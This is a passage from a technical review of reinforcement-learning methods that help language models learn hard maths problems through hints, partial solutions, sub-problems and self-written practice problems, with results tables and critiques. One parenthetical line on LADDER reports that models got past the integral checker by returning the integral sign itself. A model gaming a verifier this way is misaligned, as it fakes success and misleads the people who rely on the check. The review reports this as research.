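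The name "self-hint" is misleading about where the help comes from. The reference solutions all came from DeepSeek-R1, and Liao and colleagues kept only the problems that R1 had solved, as judged by a checking program. They contrast SAGE with three baselines that depend on a stronger model and write that SAGE learns only from hints it generates itself. However, SAGE generates only the wording of these hints, and the ideas come from R1.

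### Fresh hints, fixed hints and a stronger writer

Who writes the hint makes some difference. Liao and colleagues compared three writers on the roughly 4,500 problems that were never solved in earlier training. GPT-5 and the untrained Qwen3-4B each wrote fixed hints before training began, while the model in training wrote a new hint each time it saw a problem. Each run used one hint level. Training on these problems without hints reached only 54.1%.

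| Hint writer | Level 1, 200 updates | Level 2, 200 updates | Level 3, 200 updates | Level 2, 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fixed | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Starting model, fixed | 55.6 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 55.4 |
| Current model, fresh | 56.7 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 58.3 |

After 200 updates, the hint writers give similar results, with GPT-5 slightly ahead at level 2. With longer training, fresh hints lead the starting model's fixed hints by 2.9 points. The theory of hint strength predicts this, since a hint that suited the solver at the start becomes too strong as the solver improves. With GPT-5's hints, the scores on all six benchmarks are identical after 200 and 400 updates. Reporting the best checkpoint would produce this result if the second half of the run left the scores unchanged or lowered them.

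Fresh hints are also more varied than a single fixed one. To test whether this explains the difference, Liao and colleagues had the starting model write ten hints per problem in advance and used a different one on each visit. This scored 56.3%, so variety accounts for about 0.9 of the 2.9 points. Training visits each problem about eleven times over 400 updates of 128 problems each, so ten hints give nearly as much variety as fresh ones. The remaining 2.0 points must come from having the current model write the hints. The more likely reason seems to be that its hints more closely match what the solver can currently use. If it had just become better at writing hints, GPT-5 should have done at least as well. The gap is about the same size as the one Wang and colleagues found on Qwen3-8B.

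Letting the level rise only after failure, as the full method does, added another 0.9 points and brought the average to 59.2%.

### Whether to keep the hint in the prompt during the update

SAGE did better when the update kept the hint in the prompt, while A²D did better when the update left the sub-questions out. The two experiments in the table use different models and benchmarks, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

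| Method | Guided attempts it learns from | No hints | Hint kept | Hint removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Successes and failures | 54.1 | 59.2 | 56.5 |
| A²D | Successes only | 30.4 | 31.0 | 35.4 |

Guided attempts helped in all four cases, so removing the hint was not a disaster for SAGE.

The loss is the first suspect. Let r be the fraction of a guided group that succeeds. Let g₊ be the average gradient of log π(y | x) over the successes, where x is the bare problem, and g₋ the same average over the failures. Apart from clipping and the weighting of long and short attempts, the GRPO update with the hint removed is

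$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\sqrt{r(1-r)}\,\left(g_+-g_-\right)$$

A²D's imitation loss follows g₊ alone. This matters because the advantages in a group sum to zero, so an update that uses them has no net effect on a step that every attempt shares. If every attempt begins by subtracting 9(b + 7) because the hint recommends it, the successes make that step more likely and the failures make it less likely by the same total amount. The model then doesn't learn the step it most needs to learn. Imitating only the successes makes that step more likely on the problem without the hint.

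Keeping the hint makes the cancellation harmless in SAGE, because the hint supplies the step and the update can train the model on what comes after it. In A²D, keeping the sub-questions makes the imitation almost pointless, because it trains the solver to write the same solutions it already writes when given those sub-questions.

The hints also differ. A²D's sub-questions are vague and come from the problem alone, so they probably lead to solutions like those the solver might write unaided. SAGE's hints can contain steps from R1 that the solver would almost never produce. Solutions built on those steps would score high on Xia and colleagues' measure of hint reliance, and training the model to produce them from the problem alone means moving it far from its usual behaviour.

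SAGE's test and A²D also differ in their choice of problems. SAGE's test used only problems the model had never solved, so at least early in training, nearly every update in the removed-hint run had this mismatch. A²D adds training on unguided attempts at every problem, and it imitates guided successes only on problems the solver finds hard.

Liao and colleagues are right that removing the hint creates a mismatch between the update and the process that produced the attempts. The standard correction weights each attempt by π(y | x)/π(y | x, h), where x is the problem, y is the attempt and h is the hint. Averaged over the guided successes, this weight equals p/p_h, the unguided success rate divided by the guided one. In the four-choice problem with two choices supplied, that is 1/36. The corrected update would therefore be about as weak, on average, as training without hints. A²D benefits because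 it omits the correction, which makes its training on those attempts imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning.

Four runs with the same model, problems and hints would separate these explanations. They would cover every combination of keeping or removing the hint and including or leaving out guided failures. Repeating them with the other kind of hint would show whether the hint's source matters too. The informative run that needs the least compute is SAGE's removed-hint version with the guided failures left out. If it scored above 59.2%, the failures would explain SAGE's result. If it stayed near 56.5%, the cause would more likely be the content of the hints or the lack of unguided groups alongside them. Each run needs several random seeds, because the gap in SAGE's test is only 2.7 points.

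### Practising with and without the start of a solution

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, keep the guidance in the prompt but also train on the bare problem. Their method, privileged on-policy exploration, takes its guidance word for word from a solution by a person or another outside source:

1. Cut the solution at evenly spaced points and have the starting model continue from each opening portion, or prefix.
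2. Keep the shortest prefix from which it reaches the right answer at least once. If no prefix works, choose a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Make a guided copy of the problem, containing the prefix and an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
4. Run GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided copies.

The prefix stays the same throughout training. At first only the guided copies produce successes, but once some of the skill carries over, the unguided copies do too, and GRPO can reinforce those successes directly.

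Qu and colleagues explain the transfer by treating a solution as a path through a space of states. The model can finish the problem from some states, but it can't identify these states and rarely reaches them. The prefix puts it in such a state, and training teaches it to finish from there. Afterwards the unguided model only has to reach a similar state by itself. Qu and colleagues use the term "stitching" for combining reaching the state with finishing from it. Stitching is easier for models that reason at length because they often go back to restate and check earlier steps, so their guided attempts also pass through states close to the start of the problem.

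Qu and colleagues tested this by instructing the model to use the partial solution silently, without repeating or paraphrasing it. Compared with the original instruction, the model solved more problems with guidance but did worse without it, measured by pass@32. Restating the guidance therefore seems to help transfer to unguided attempts. A simpler explanation than overlapping states may be that restated steps are part of the rewarded text, so the update trains the model to write them, which it can't do if they appear only in the prompt. In that case the model learns to imitate parts of the supplied solution in its own words, although Qu and colleagues present the method as one that never uses solutions as training targets.

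The experiments use Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 hard problems, each of which the model had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy without guidance, in per cent. The last two rows are for supervised fine-tuning, one on whole solutions and the other on the prefix followed by the model's own correct continuation.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
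|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Whole solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Prefix and continuation | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

Some problems can still be solved after 128 failed attempts. The untrained model solved 7.4% of these problems within 16 new attempts, and GRPO without any guidance raised that to 32.9%. POPE improves on GRPO by another 9.6 points at pass@16 but only 1.9 at pass@1. Because the model trained on these problems, some of the improvement may come from memorizing particular answers. This concern doesn't apply to the two competitions, where POPE leads GRPO by about one problem on AIME and two on HMMT. When the training set also included about 1,000 easier problems, POPE's lead at pass@1 was 0.1 points on AIME and 3.4 on HMMT.

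The last row is relevant to the dispute over removing the hint. Like A²D, it trains the model to write guided successes from the bare problem and leaves out the failures. This helped somewhat on the hard problems but lowered the AIME score by ten points, so leaving out the failures isn't enough to make removing the hint safe. One difference is that the imitated text here begins with someone else's writing, whereas A²D's solver wrote everything it imitates. Another is that this model had no reinforcement learning alongside the imitation. Qu and colleagues found that adding it afterwards brought almost no benefit over ordinary GRPO. The fine-tuned model's attempts had become too similar to find new solutions.

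### Sub-problems with answers of their own

A²D and DAC-RL have no stored answers for their sub-questions, but the intermediate results in a worked solution can serve as such answers. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use them this way in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*. DeepSeek-V3.2 reads a reference solution and writes four problems of increasing difficulty, each with a numerical answer. The fourth is the original problem. The model in training sees all four and answers them in order in half of its attempts, and sees only the original in the rest.

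The verifier checks each answer, but answers after the first mistake get no credit, so right, right, wrong, right counts as right, right, wrong, wrong. GRPO then compares the attempts separately on each sub-problem and applies the resulting advantage only to the text that answers that sub-problem. The model can therefore learn from an attempt that gets only halfway, even if no attempt reaches the end. The method, SCRL (subproblem curriculum reinforcement learning), is meant to help with both zero-reward problems and wrong steps in successful attempts.

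One training problem is to count the ways a ball can leave a corner of an equilateral triangle and first return to a corner after exactly 2009 bounces. The first sub-problem is to find how many bounces it takes to reach a corner with coordinates a and b in a grid of reflected triangles. The second contains the answer to the first, because it states that 2(a + b) − 3 must equal 2009. Since the prompt shows all the sub-problems at once, the model can copy that answer. The instructions for writing sub-problems make this more likely, because each one is supposed to build on the last and also make sense by itself. Some of the apparent progress on early sub-problems may therefore come from copying answers found in later ones.

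SCRL had a higher average score than GRPO across seven mathematics benchmarks: 35.0% versus 30.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 38.3% versus 36.4% for Qwen3-14B-Base, and 16.4% versus 15.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. As with SAGE, each figure is for the checkpoint with the best average validation score. The results for the variants below are all for Qwen3-4B-Base and cover five of the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
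|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.3 |
| GRPO, with the sub-problems as separate training problems | 41.7 |
| SCRL, rewarding only the final answer | 43.9 |
| SCRL, giving credit after a mistake | 41.9 |
| SCRL, with sub-problems by Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 43.0 |
| SCRL | 44.2 |

Nearly all of the 3.9-point gain over GRPO remained when the sub-problems were only hints and the verifier checked only the final answer. Accuracy was then 43.9%, just 0.3 points lower than with the full method. Checking intermediate answers without the rule about mistakes made the result worse. The table therefore doesn't support Jiang and colleagues' claim that the gain comes largely from the finer rewards. Those rewards may matter less than showing the model a path through the problem in half of its attempts.

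Using the weaker writer lowered performance by 1.2 points, and it too had the reference solution. As in SAGE's comparison with GPT-5, the writer's skill matters less once it has a good solution to work from. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is also more capable than the base model it was helping, so the model isn't quite writing hints for itself.

### Learning to write the plan before seeing the solution

None of these methods teaches the model to produce guidance from the bare problem. SAGE's model writes hints only with R1's solution in view, and at test time it has no hints at all. Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, propose to train one set of weights on three tasks:

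- Hindsight: given a problem and its solution, write the plan behind the solution.
- Foresight: given only the problem, write that same plan.
- Solving: given the problem and a plan, write a solution.

At test time the model uses foresight to write a plan and then follows it. The researchers expect this to work because recovering the idea behind a known proof should be easier than discovering it. The hindsight task supplies plans for training the other two tasks, and because it is also trained, its plans may improve from round to round.

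One detailed version of the method is for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The model writes several plans for a theorem, each with a one-sentence idea and a more detailed outline. The solver tries each plan repeatedly without seeing the reference proof. A plan scores higher if more attempts succeed and the proofs are shorter. Training keeps the best plan if its score is above a threshold, along with the shortest proof the solver found using it. A theorem contributes nothing if every attempt fails, so the zero-reward problem remains for theorems the solver can't prove even with help.

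Simon and colleagues have published the design and code but no results. The main doubt about the idea is hindsight bias. A plan written with the proof in view may include a step that makes sense only to someone who knows how the proof ends, and a model can't learn to predict such a plan from the theorem alone. The only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt to avoid this. They acknowledge that the solver may also learn to ignore the plans. The score wouldn't reveal this because it doesn't compare success rates with and without a plan. Their software can already attempt a proof without a plan, so subtracting that success rate from the score would be an easy fix. DAC-RL's reward also lacks such a comparison.

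This design also starts with outside help, with GPT-5.4-mini writing the plans for the first 15,000 theorems. A capable enough model could skip that stage. Every later theorem comes with a proof from Lean's mathematical library.

### How much of the gain belongs to the model

On the same problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 42.3% with SAGE, while a copy trained to imitate R1's solutions fell to 23.2%. So a supplied solution helps these models little unless they practise on the problem themselves. But GRPO reached 41.1% with no solutions, so R1's solutions and the hints together added only 1.2 points.

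Gains of this size don't seem to require a known solution. A²D, which uses only the final answers, beat GRPO by more than SAGE did on Qwen2.5-7B and by less on Llama-3.2-3B. The training sets and benchmarks differ, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better, but it makes it doubtful that these models gained much knowledge from R1.

Jiang and colleagues' results at 64 attempts support the same conclusion. Averaged over their seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 60.0% of problems within 64 attempts before training, 55.9% after GRPO and 60.7% after SCRL. The reported improvement in pass@64 is over GRPO, which lowered the score, while SCRL left it about the same as before training. The model trained to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2's full solutions scored highest, at 63.6%, even though its accuracy on a single attempt was seven points below SCRL's. Imitating whole solutions may have taught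 the model some new methods that hints did not.

SAGE could be run without the reference solutions, so that the model wrote its three levels of hint from the problem alone. With the same rules, problems and number of attempts, the drop in accuracy would directly measure what R1 contributed. Neither SAGE's experiments nor the others include such a run. Whenever Liao and colleagues compared hint writers, they gave every writer R1's solution.

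## Training on easier problems the model writes for itself

Easier problems that a model writes for itself have no stored answers to check against. One early method solved this by working in a subject where a program can check the answer to any problem, including those the model has just written.

### Integrals that a program can check

An indefinite integral asks for a function whose derivative is the given one. Finding it may take a clever substitution, but checking a proposed answer is easy. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, used this to train models on simplified versions of hard integrals. Their program picks five random points between −10 and 10 and numerically integrates the given function over a short interval around each. A proposed answer passes if it gives the same five values to within 1%. (Early on, models got past the check by returning the integral sign itself, so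 the researchers added filters.)

To write the variants, the model lists ways of changing an integral, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. It then applies a few of these changes to a hard integral and simplifies the resulting variants in the same way, up to three levels down. GRPO trains the model on the variants. The published algorithm doesn't order them from easy to hard, but the model solves the easier ones first.

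The model is a poor judge of what is easier. In the paper's own example, the original integrand and its three successive simplifications are

$$\frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1},\qquad \frac{x^2}{x^4+1},\qquad \frac{1}{x^2+1},\qquad \frac{1}{x^2}$$

The first denominator is (x² + 1)², so the original equals 1/(x² + 1), the variant two levels below it. The variant between them is much harder than either, and its answer combines logarithms and arctangents. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than the integrals they came from. About 8% took symbolic software more than five seconds to solve. Variants that the model always fails waste computation but do no other harm.

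The first experiment used 110 university-level integrals that GPT-4o could solve and Llama-3.2-3B could not. Training on about 5,000 simplified variants of ten of them raised Llama's accuracy on the other 100 from 1% to 82%. With ten attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 2%. When reinforcement learning used just the ten original integrals, accuracy never rose above 3% and fell to zero within 30 updates. Because this control used ten problems instead of 5,000, it can't show that simplified variants are better than an equal number of other integrals. A program could generate those other integrals by differentiating random functions, since each derivative is a problem whose answer is the original function.

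Training a 7-billion-parameter model on variants of questions from past MIT Integration Bees raised its score on the 20-question qualifying exam for 2025 from 50% to 73%. Simonds and Yoshiyama then ran a separate round of training for each question it still got wrong, using about 800 variants of that question, and the score rose to 90%. They counted a question as solved if any attempt during the 100 training updates was correct, so the 90% isn't comparable with accuracy on a single attempt.

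### Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress

Most mathematics problems have no check like this. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) therefore judge invented problems by whether practising on them makes a model better at real problems. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One copy, the teacher, writes problems, and the other, the student, practises on them.

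The real problems come from collections of competition mathematics, and the model had failed each of them in 128 attempts. The teacher never sees them. Its prompt, which is the same every time, asks for an original problem on a topic such as algebra or geometry, together with the answer. One round goes like this:

1. The teacher writes four sets of 64 problems with answers.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten updates, with the teacher's answers in the verifier.
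3. Each trained copy attempts a random sample of 64 real problems.
4. The set's reward is the average gain in accuracy over the student's starting point.
5. A reinforcement learning update makes the teacher more likely to write problems like those in the better sets. The student copies are then discarded.

If θ is the student at the start of the round, θ′ with indices k and j is the j-th copy after training on set X_k, and Q is the sample of real problems, the reward is

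$$R(X_k)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\Big[\operatorname{Acc}(\theta'_{k,j},Q)-\operatorname{Acc}(\theta,Q)\Big]$$

Every problem in a set gets the same reward, so a useless problem can get a high reward if the others in its set are useful. The teacher needs many rounds to learn which kinds of problem help.

If the student always returned to the same starting point, the teacher would only learn to help a student at that level. SOAR therefore promotes the student when the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01. Of the four copies trained on the problem set with the highest reward, the one with the median gain becomes the new starting point. The threshold is low, since a gain of 0.01 on 64 real problems is about two-thirds of a problem. In the HARP run that the paper plots, the reward dropped after a promotion because the old problems no longer helped as much, then recovered as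 the teacher adapted through feedback that A²D lacks.

Sundaram and colleagues call the combined sets that led to promotions the promotion questions. No run had more than four promotions, and the final collections held between 128 and 256 problems.

### Results on problems that had failed 128 times

Sundaram and colleagues measured the value of the promotion questions by training new student models on them together with half of the real problems, then testing the models on the other half. The table shows percentage accuracy on test problems from two collections, MATH and HARP.

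| Practice material | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 0.5 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems only, four times the rollouts | 1.4 | 12.4 | not tested |
| Hard problems and promotion questions | 1.7 | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH problems | 2.1 | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Hard problems and 6,750 real MATH problems | 2.7 | 22.0 | 16.2 |

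Sundaram and colleagues point out that the untrained model solves some of these problems because the test draws new samples. Qwen3-4B solved some of POPE's hard problems for the same reason.

On MATH, adding the promotion questions raises pass@32 by 9.3 points over training on the hard problems alone, or about 33 of the 360 test problems. Using four times as many rollouts adds only 2.8 points. At pass@1, the extra rollouts close most of the gap, reaching 1.4% against 1.7% with the promotion questions. They also use less compute than finding the questions, since a SOAR run took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, 16 to 20 times the GPU time of training one student. Training longer on the hard problems wouldn't have been a better use of that time, because test accuracy fell in the later stages.

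The promotion questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which was not used in training the teacher. Pass@32 was 12.0% with the questions from the HARP runs and 10.6% with those from the MATH runs, compared with 6.9% with hard problems alone.

Ordinary practice problems, where they exist, work at least as well as SOAR's. Training on 128 random problems from the MATH training set gave better results on MATH than training on the promotion questions, and about equally good results on HARP. Llama-3.2-3B apparently benefits from many kinds of easier practice, and SOAR's advantage is that nobody had to supply the problems.

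### Useful problems with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the promotion questions. It judged 64.6% of them well posed and only 32.8% to have a correct answer. Some are sound, such as one that asks for the area of a one-metre path around a 15-by-8-metre garden (50 square metres). A flawed one defines f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), asks for "the value of x", and gives the answer as 2, although there is no equation to solve.

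The researchers conclude that the structure of a question matters more than the correctness of its answer. But the wrong answers may have done little harm for a less surprising reason. The student earns the main reward by matching the teacher's answer, so when that answer is wrong and the student never produces it, the student learns almost nothing from the problem. It can still learn from a small reward for putting its answer in the required box. Most of the learning may therefore have come from the third of the questions with correct answers. A wrong answer is more harmful when the student makes the same mistake, which is quite possible because the student and teacher are copies of one model.

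The stronger conclusion rests on a comparison with a teacher that had a different reward. Its answers were correct more often (55.5%), but its questions helped less. Those questions were also far less varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. Retraining students on the promotion questions with corrected answers, and on only those whose answers were right, would settle the question.

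### Rewarding progress or rewarding difficulty

SOAR's reward is grounded, meaning it depends on something outside the model, in this case the known answers to real problems. Many methods that invent problems use an intrinsic reward instead, which they compute from the model's own outputs. This takes much less compute, because the student doesn't have to train before the teacher gets its reward.

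Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with an intrinsic reward for comparison. The student attempts each invented problem 32 times. If s is the share of attempts that match the teacher's answer, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, and their summary of the project mentions a success rate of about 50%. But the formula gives a reward of 0.5 for a problem that the student solves half the time and 0.97 for one that it solves once in 32 attempts, so the teacher earns the most reward by writing problems that the student almost always fails. An intrinsic reward that peaked at a 50% success rate might have worked better.

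With 128 questions from each teacher, students reached an average pass@32 of 19.1% on MATH with the grounded teachers and 14.1% with the intrinsic ones. On HARP the figures were 11.2% and 9.6%. The grounded teachers were also much more reliable. All four gave similar results, whereas one of the three intrinsic teachers wrote questions that produced little or no progress on any of the three collections, though other intrinsic teachers wrote very effective ones. One failure among seven teachers is weak evidence of a difference in reliability, since a random failure would fall on an intrinsic teacher 43% of the time.

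The loss of variety is better evidence. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct problems a collection effectively contains, allowing for near-duplicates. For sets of 128 questions, the scores were:

| Source of the questions | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 34.9 |
| Grounded teachers, HARP | 34.7 |
| Grounded teachers, MATH | 32.0 |
| Promotion questions | 28.3 |
| Intrinsic teachers | 10.8 |

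Variety fell during training as the intrinsic reward rose. The difference between the two reward formulas may explain this. The intrinsic reward for a set is the average of the problems' separate scores, so a teacher that finds one high-scoring type of problem can write it 64 times without lowering its reward. The grounded reward depends on what the student learns from the whole set, and 64 near-copies probably teach it less than 64 different problems.

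The untrained teacher could already write useful questions. Some students that practised on its questions did as well as those with a grounded teacher, but the results varied more from run to run. Training the teacher mainly made it produce good sets of questions more reliably.

### Whether learning to teach improves solving

Sundaram and colleagues also had a teacher trained to write useful practice problems attempt the hard MATH test problems itself. It solved them no better than the untrained model. The untrained model's accuracy on these problems is only 0.3%, so a modest improvement at ordinary mathematics might not show. The test also does not cover the reverse direction, in which a promoted student would write problems. Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also saw no improvement in solving from training on decomposition.

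In SOAR, the teacher's problems improve the student, and the student's progress improves the teacher's reward. When Sundaram and colleagues removed promotion, so that the teacher no longer had to keep up with a better student, the teacher's questions became less useful. The two roles can help each other in this way without skill at one carrying over to the other, and the evidence so far suggests that little skill carries over.

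### When easy problems slow down hard ones

Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems to a set of hard ones made Qwen3-4B-Instruct worse at the hard ones, whereas SOAR's results suggest that adding them should help. The model could solve the easier problems about 30% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
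|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |

Qu and colleagues attribute the decline to ray interference, a term from earlier work on multi-task reinforcement learning. In ray interference, training on a mixture favours the tasks that already bring reward. Suppose the model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, as in their version of GRPO. The average squared advantage is then roughly p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.21 for the easy problem and 0.001 for the hard one, so the easy problem has a much larger effect on the weights. Because both problems use the same weights, training on the easy problem can also make the rare approach that solves the hard one even rarer.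 Progress on the easy problem then hinders progress on the hard one, where accuracy plateaus.

They illustrated this by training the model on pairs of problems, one easy and one hard. Adding an unrelated easy problem made the model learn the hard one much more slowly than training on the hard one alone. A closely related easy problem interfered much less, though the paper describes its effect as a slight speed-up in one place and a delay in another. The related and unrelated problems were equally difficult for the untrained model, so the difference must come from their content. But this is a single small experiment, and similarity between the texts of two problems is only a rough measure of whether they need the same skills.

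Some of the decline in the larger runs may simply be because the model practised on each hard problem less often, since hard problems make up only a fifth of the mixture with 1,000 easy ones. But less practice wouldn't by itself explain why pass@32 on the hard problems levelled off in the run with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, while it kept rising in the run without easy ones. Adding POPE's partial solutions to the prompts prevented most of the damage, with pass@1 at 14.3% and 14.0% in the two mixtures.

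The conflict with SOAR has no obvious explanation, because SOAR's own control runs rule out several. SOAR chooses problems by their measured effect on hard ones, which should remove those that interfere, but random MATH problems helped its students just as much, so selection doesn't explain the conflict. Training order doesn't explain it either. On MATH, the students practised on easier problems for 64 updates and then switched to the hard ones, so the two never competed, but on HARP and OlympiadBench they trained on both throughout and still improved. The proportion of easy problems can't be decisive, since the best HARP result came from mixing 6,750 easy problems with 714 hard ones.

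The two groups also tested on different problems. Qu and colleagues used the same 256 hard problems that the model had trained on, while Sundaram and colleagues used problems that it had never seen. In Qu and colleagues' results, easy problems lowered accuracy on the hard problems but raised it on both competitions, AIME and HMMT, which were new to the model. Part of the decline may therefore have come from the model memorizing the hard problems less. But AIME and HMMT are much easier than the hard set, so those results can't show how accuracy would have changed on new problems of the same difficulty as the hard set.

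The models also had different amounts to gain and lose from easier problems. Qwen3-4B improved a great deal when trained on hard problems alone, so adding easy ones could disrupt a lot of progress. Llama-3.2-3B barely improved with that training. It's also the weaker model, and easier problems could probably still teach it basic techniques that Qwen3-4B already had.

Huang and colleagues' theory of implicit curricula fits some of these results. Llama's unsolved MATH problems may be only a little harder than its practice problems, while the gap between Qwen's easy and hard sets may be wide enough to stall progress. But the theory also predicts no progress from training on the hardest problems alone. It can explain why easy problems might fail to help Qwen3-4B, but not why they did harm, so some interference also seems necessary to explain the results.

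Training both models on both training sets, with half of each hard set held back for testing, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the measurement.

### Who writes the easier problems in later methods

As with SAGE's hints, a gain from easier problems is weaker evidence of self-improvement if a stronger model supplied the problems. *TD-Grokking* (Xi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) decomposes zero-reward problems during training.

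*Asking the Right Questions* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses easier problems only at test time, without changing the solver's weights. In one example, the task is to find the probability that a random circle of six coins can be rotated so that every head lands where there was a tail. A model first writes a "stepping stone", the same question for four coins. The solver's answer to this, 11/16, is not checked. The solver then tackles the original problem with the smaller one and its solution in the prompt, and gets 15/32.

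With gpt-oss-120b in both roles, the average stepping stone raised accuracy on BeyondAIME from 69.8% to 72.8%. It made almost no difference on two AIME exams, where the model ran at low reasoning effort. Individual stepping stones varied widely. Hu and colleagues generated 20 per problem at high effort, used half of the solver's attempts to choose the best one, and measured its effect on the other half. The best ones raised accuracy by an average of 13 points, but many others lowered it. Hu and colleagues suspect that some were misleading and that others were too hard, which left a wrong solution in the prompt. The best of 20 random competition-style problems didn't improve accuracy, so an extra worked example isn't enough by itself.

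Picking the best stepping stone requires the answer to the original problem, so the researchers trained smaller models to write good ones, using examples that gpt-oss-120b wrote for 918 old AIME problems. After this training, stepping stones from Qwen3-8B raised the average accuracy of the gpt-oss-120b solver by 3.1 points, compared with 0.6 before. This supports SOAR's separation of teaching from solving, since it shows that a small model can write useful stepping stones for a much larger solver, although the small model learned to do this from the larger model's own stepping stones.

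Hu and colleagues also tested recursion, writing a simpler version of each simpler problem, but the results were erratic or worse. Writing up to three stepping stones in sequence, each with the original problem and the earlier stepping stones in view, worked better. With gpt-oss-120b as the writer, three stepping stones beat one by an average of 3.9 points. Repeated simplification may produce problems that are no longer relevant to the original. Simonds and Yoshiyama found that their third-level variants for the Integration Bee had become trivial and irrelevant, and stopped at two levels.

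Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, use recursion in both directions, and stronger models do the writing. They started with about 78,000 existing mathematics problems and found that gpt-oss-120b had a mixture of successes and failures in eight attempts on only 12.2% of them. It failed every attempt on 6.3% and solved the rest every time. For a model this strong, most of the training set is useless because it's too easy. Their method turns the hard problems into new ones of suitable difficulty:

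1. A strong model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, solves a hard problem and splits it into up to three easier ones. It can split those again, up to three levels down.
2. A split survives only if showing the worked sub-problems to a weaker model makes that model better at the problem above them.
3. The strong model writes harder variants of the simplest sub-problems and combines them, level by level, into new problems with the same structure as the original.
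4. The new problems join the training set if gpt-oss-120b solves them in some attempts but not all, with at least one complete solution inside the length limit.

The strong models also supply the answers, and the method checks these by having the same models solve the new problems. Three other models then reviewed a sample of 150 problems. All three rejected the answer for 8.0% of the problems, and a majority accepted it for 80.0%. These answers are far more reliable than those of SOAR's teacher, but they come from outside the model being trained. That model attempts the problems so that the researchers can choose those of the right difficulty.

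Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with a limit of 16K tokens per solution and tested it at several limits. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.3 | 75.9 |
| Existing problems of suitable difficulty | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Direct variations on hard problems | 66.4 | 75.6 |
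| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6 | 77.4 |

At the 16K-token limit, the method gains 8.3 points over the untrained model, but training on suitable problems selected from the existing set gains 5.8. With 32K tokens, the method's gain shrinks to 1.5 points, so much of the improvement at 16K must come from learning to finish sooner. The result on 47 especially hard competition problems is more impressive because the gain persists with the longer limit. Accuracy on these problems rose from 16.2% to 27.1%, or by about five problems. Training on the existing problems reached 18.9%, and training on direct variations reached 20.6%.

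The structure of the new problems seems to matter when a stronger model writes them. To find out whether a model could do this for itself, Lu and colleagues would need a run in which gpt-oss-120b did all the splitting and writing. The first step is to solve the starting problems, so gpt-oss-120b couldn't start with the ones it always fails unless someone supplied the solutions.

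## Measurements of whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Most of the gains described so far are in pass@1, which can rise even if the model only gets more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. To find out whether it can also solve new problems, researchers plot pass@k against k, the number of attempts.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose a benchmark has ten problems, and an untrained model solves each of them on 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves each of six problems on 60% of its attempts and never solves the other four.

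| Attempts per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 36% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 32 | 81% | 60% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 60% |

The curves cross at about 18 attempts. Training made the model seven times as accurate on one attempt, but it also left the model unable to solve four problems it could solve before. If training had made new problems solvable without losing any, the trained model would have stayed ahead at 128 attempts too.

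A test that stops at a small k can miss the crossing. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pass@k to measure whether a model's reasoning ability has expanded, but stops at k = 8 to save computation. In the example, the trained model is 26 points ahead at k = 8.

### Failures, token limits and lucky guesses

POPE and SOAR showed that a model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of one in 100, it will fail 128 times in a row 28% of the time. When problems are selected because the untrained model failed every attempt, its original score on them is zero, so a fair comparison needs new samples from that model.

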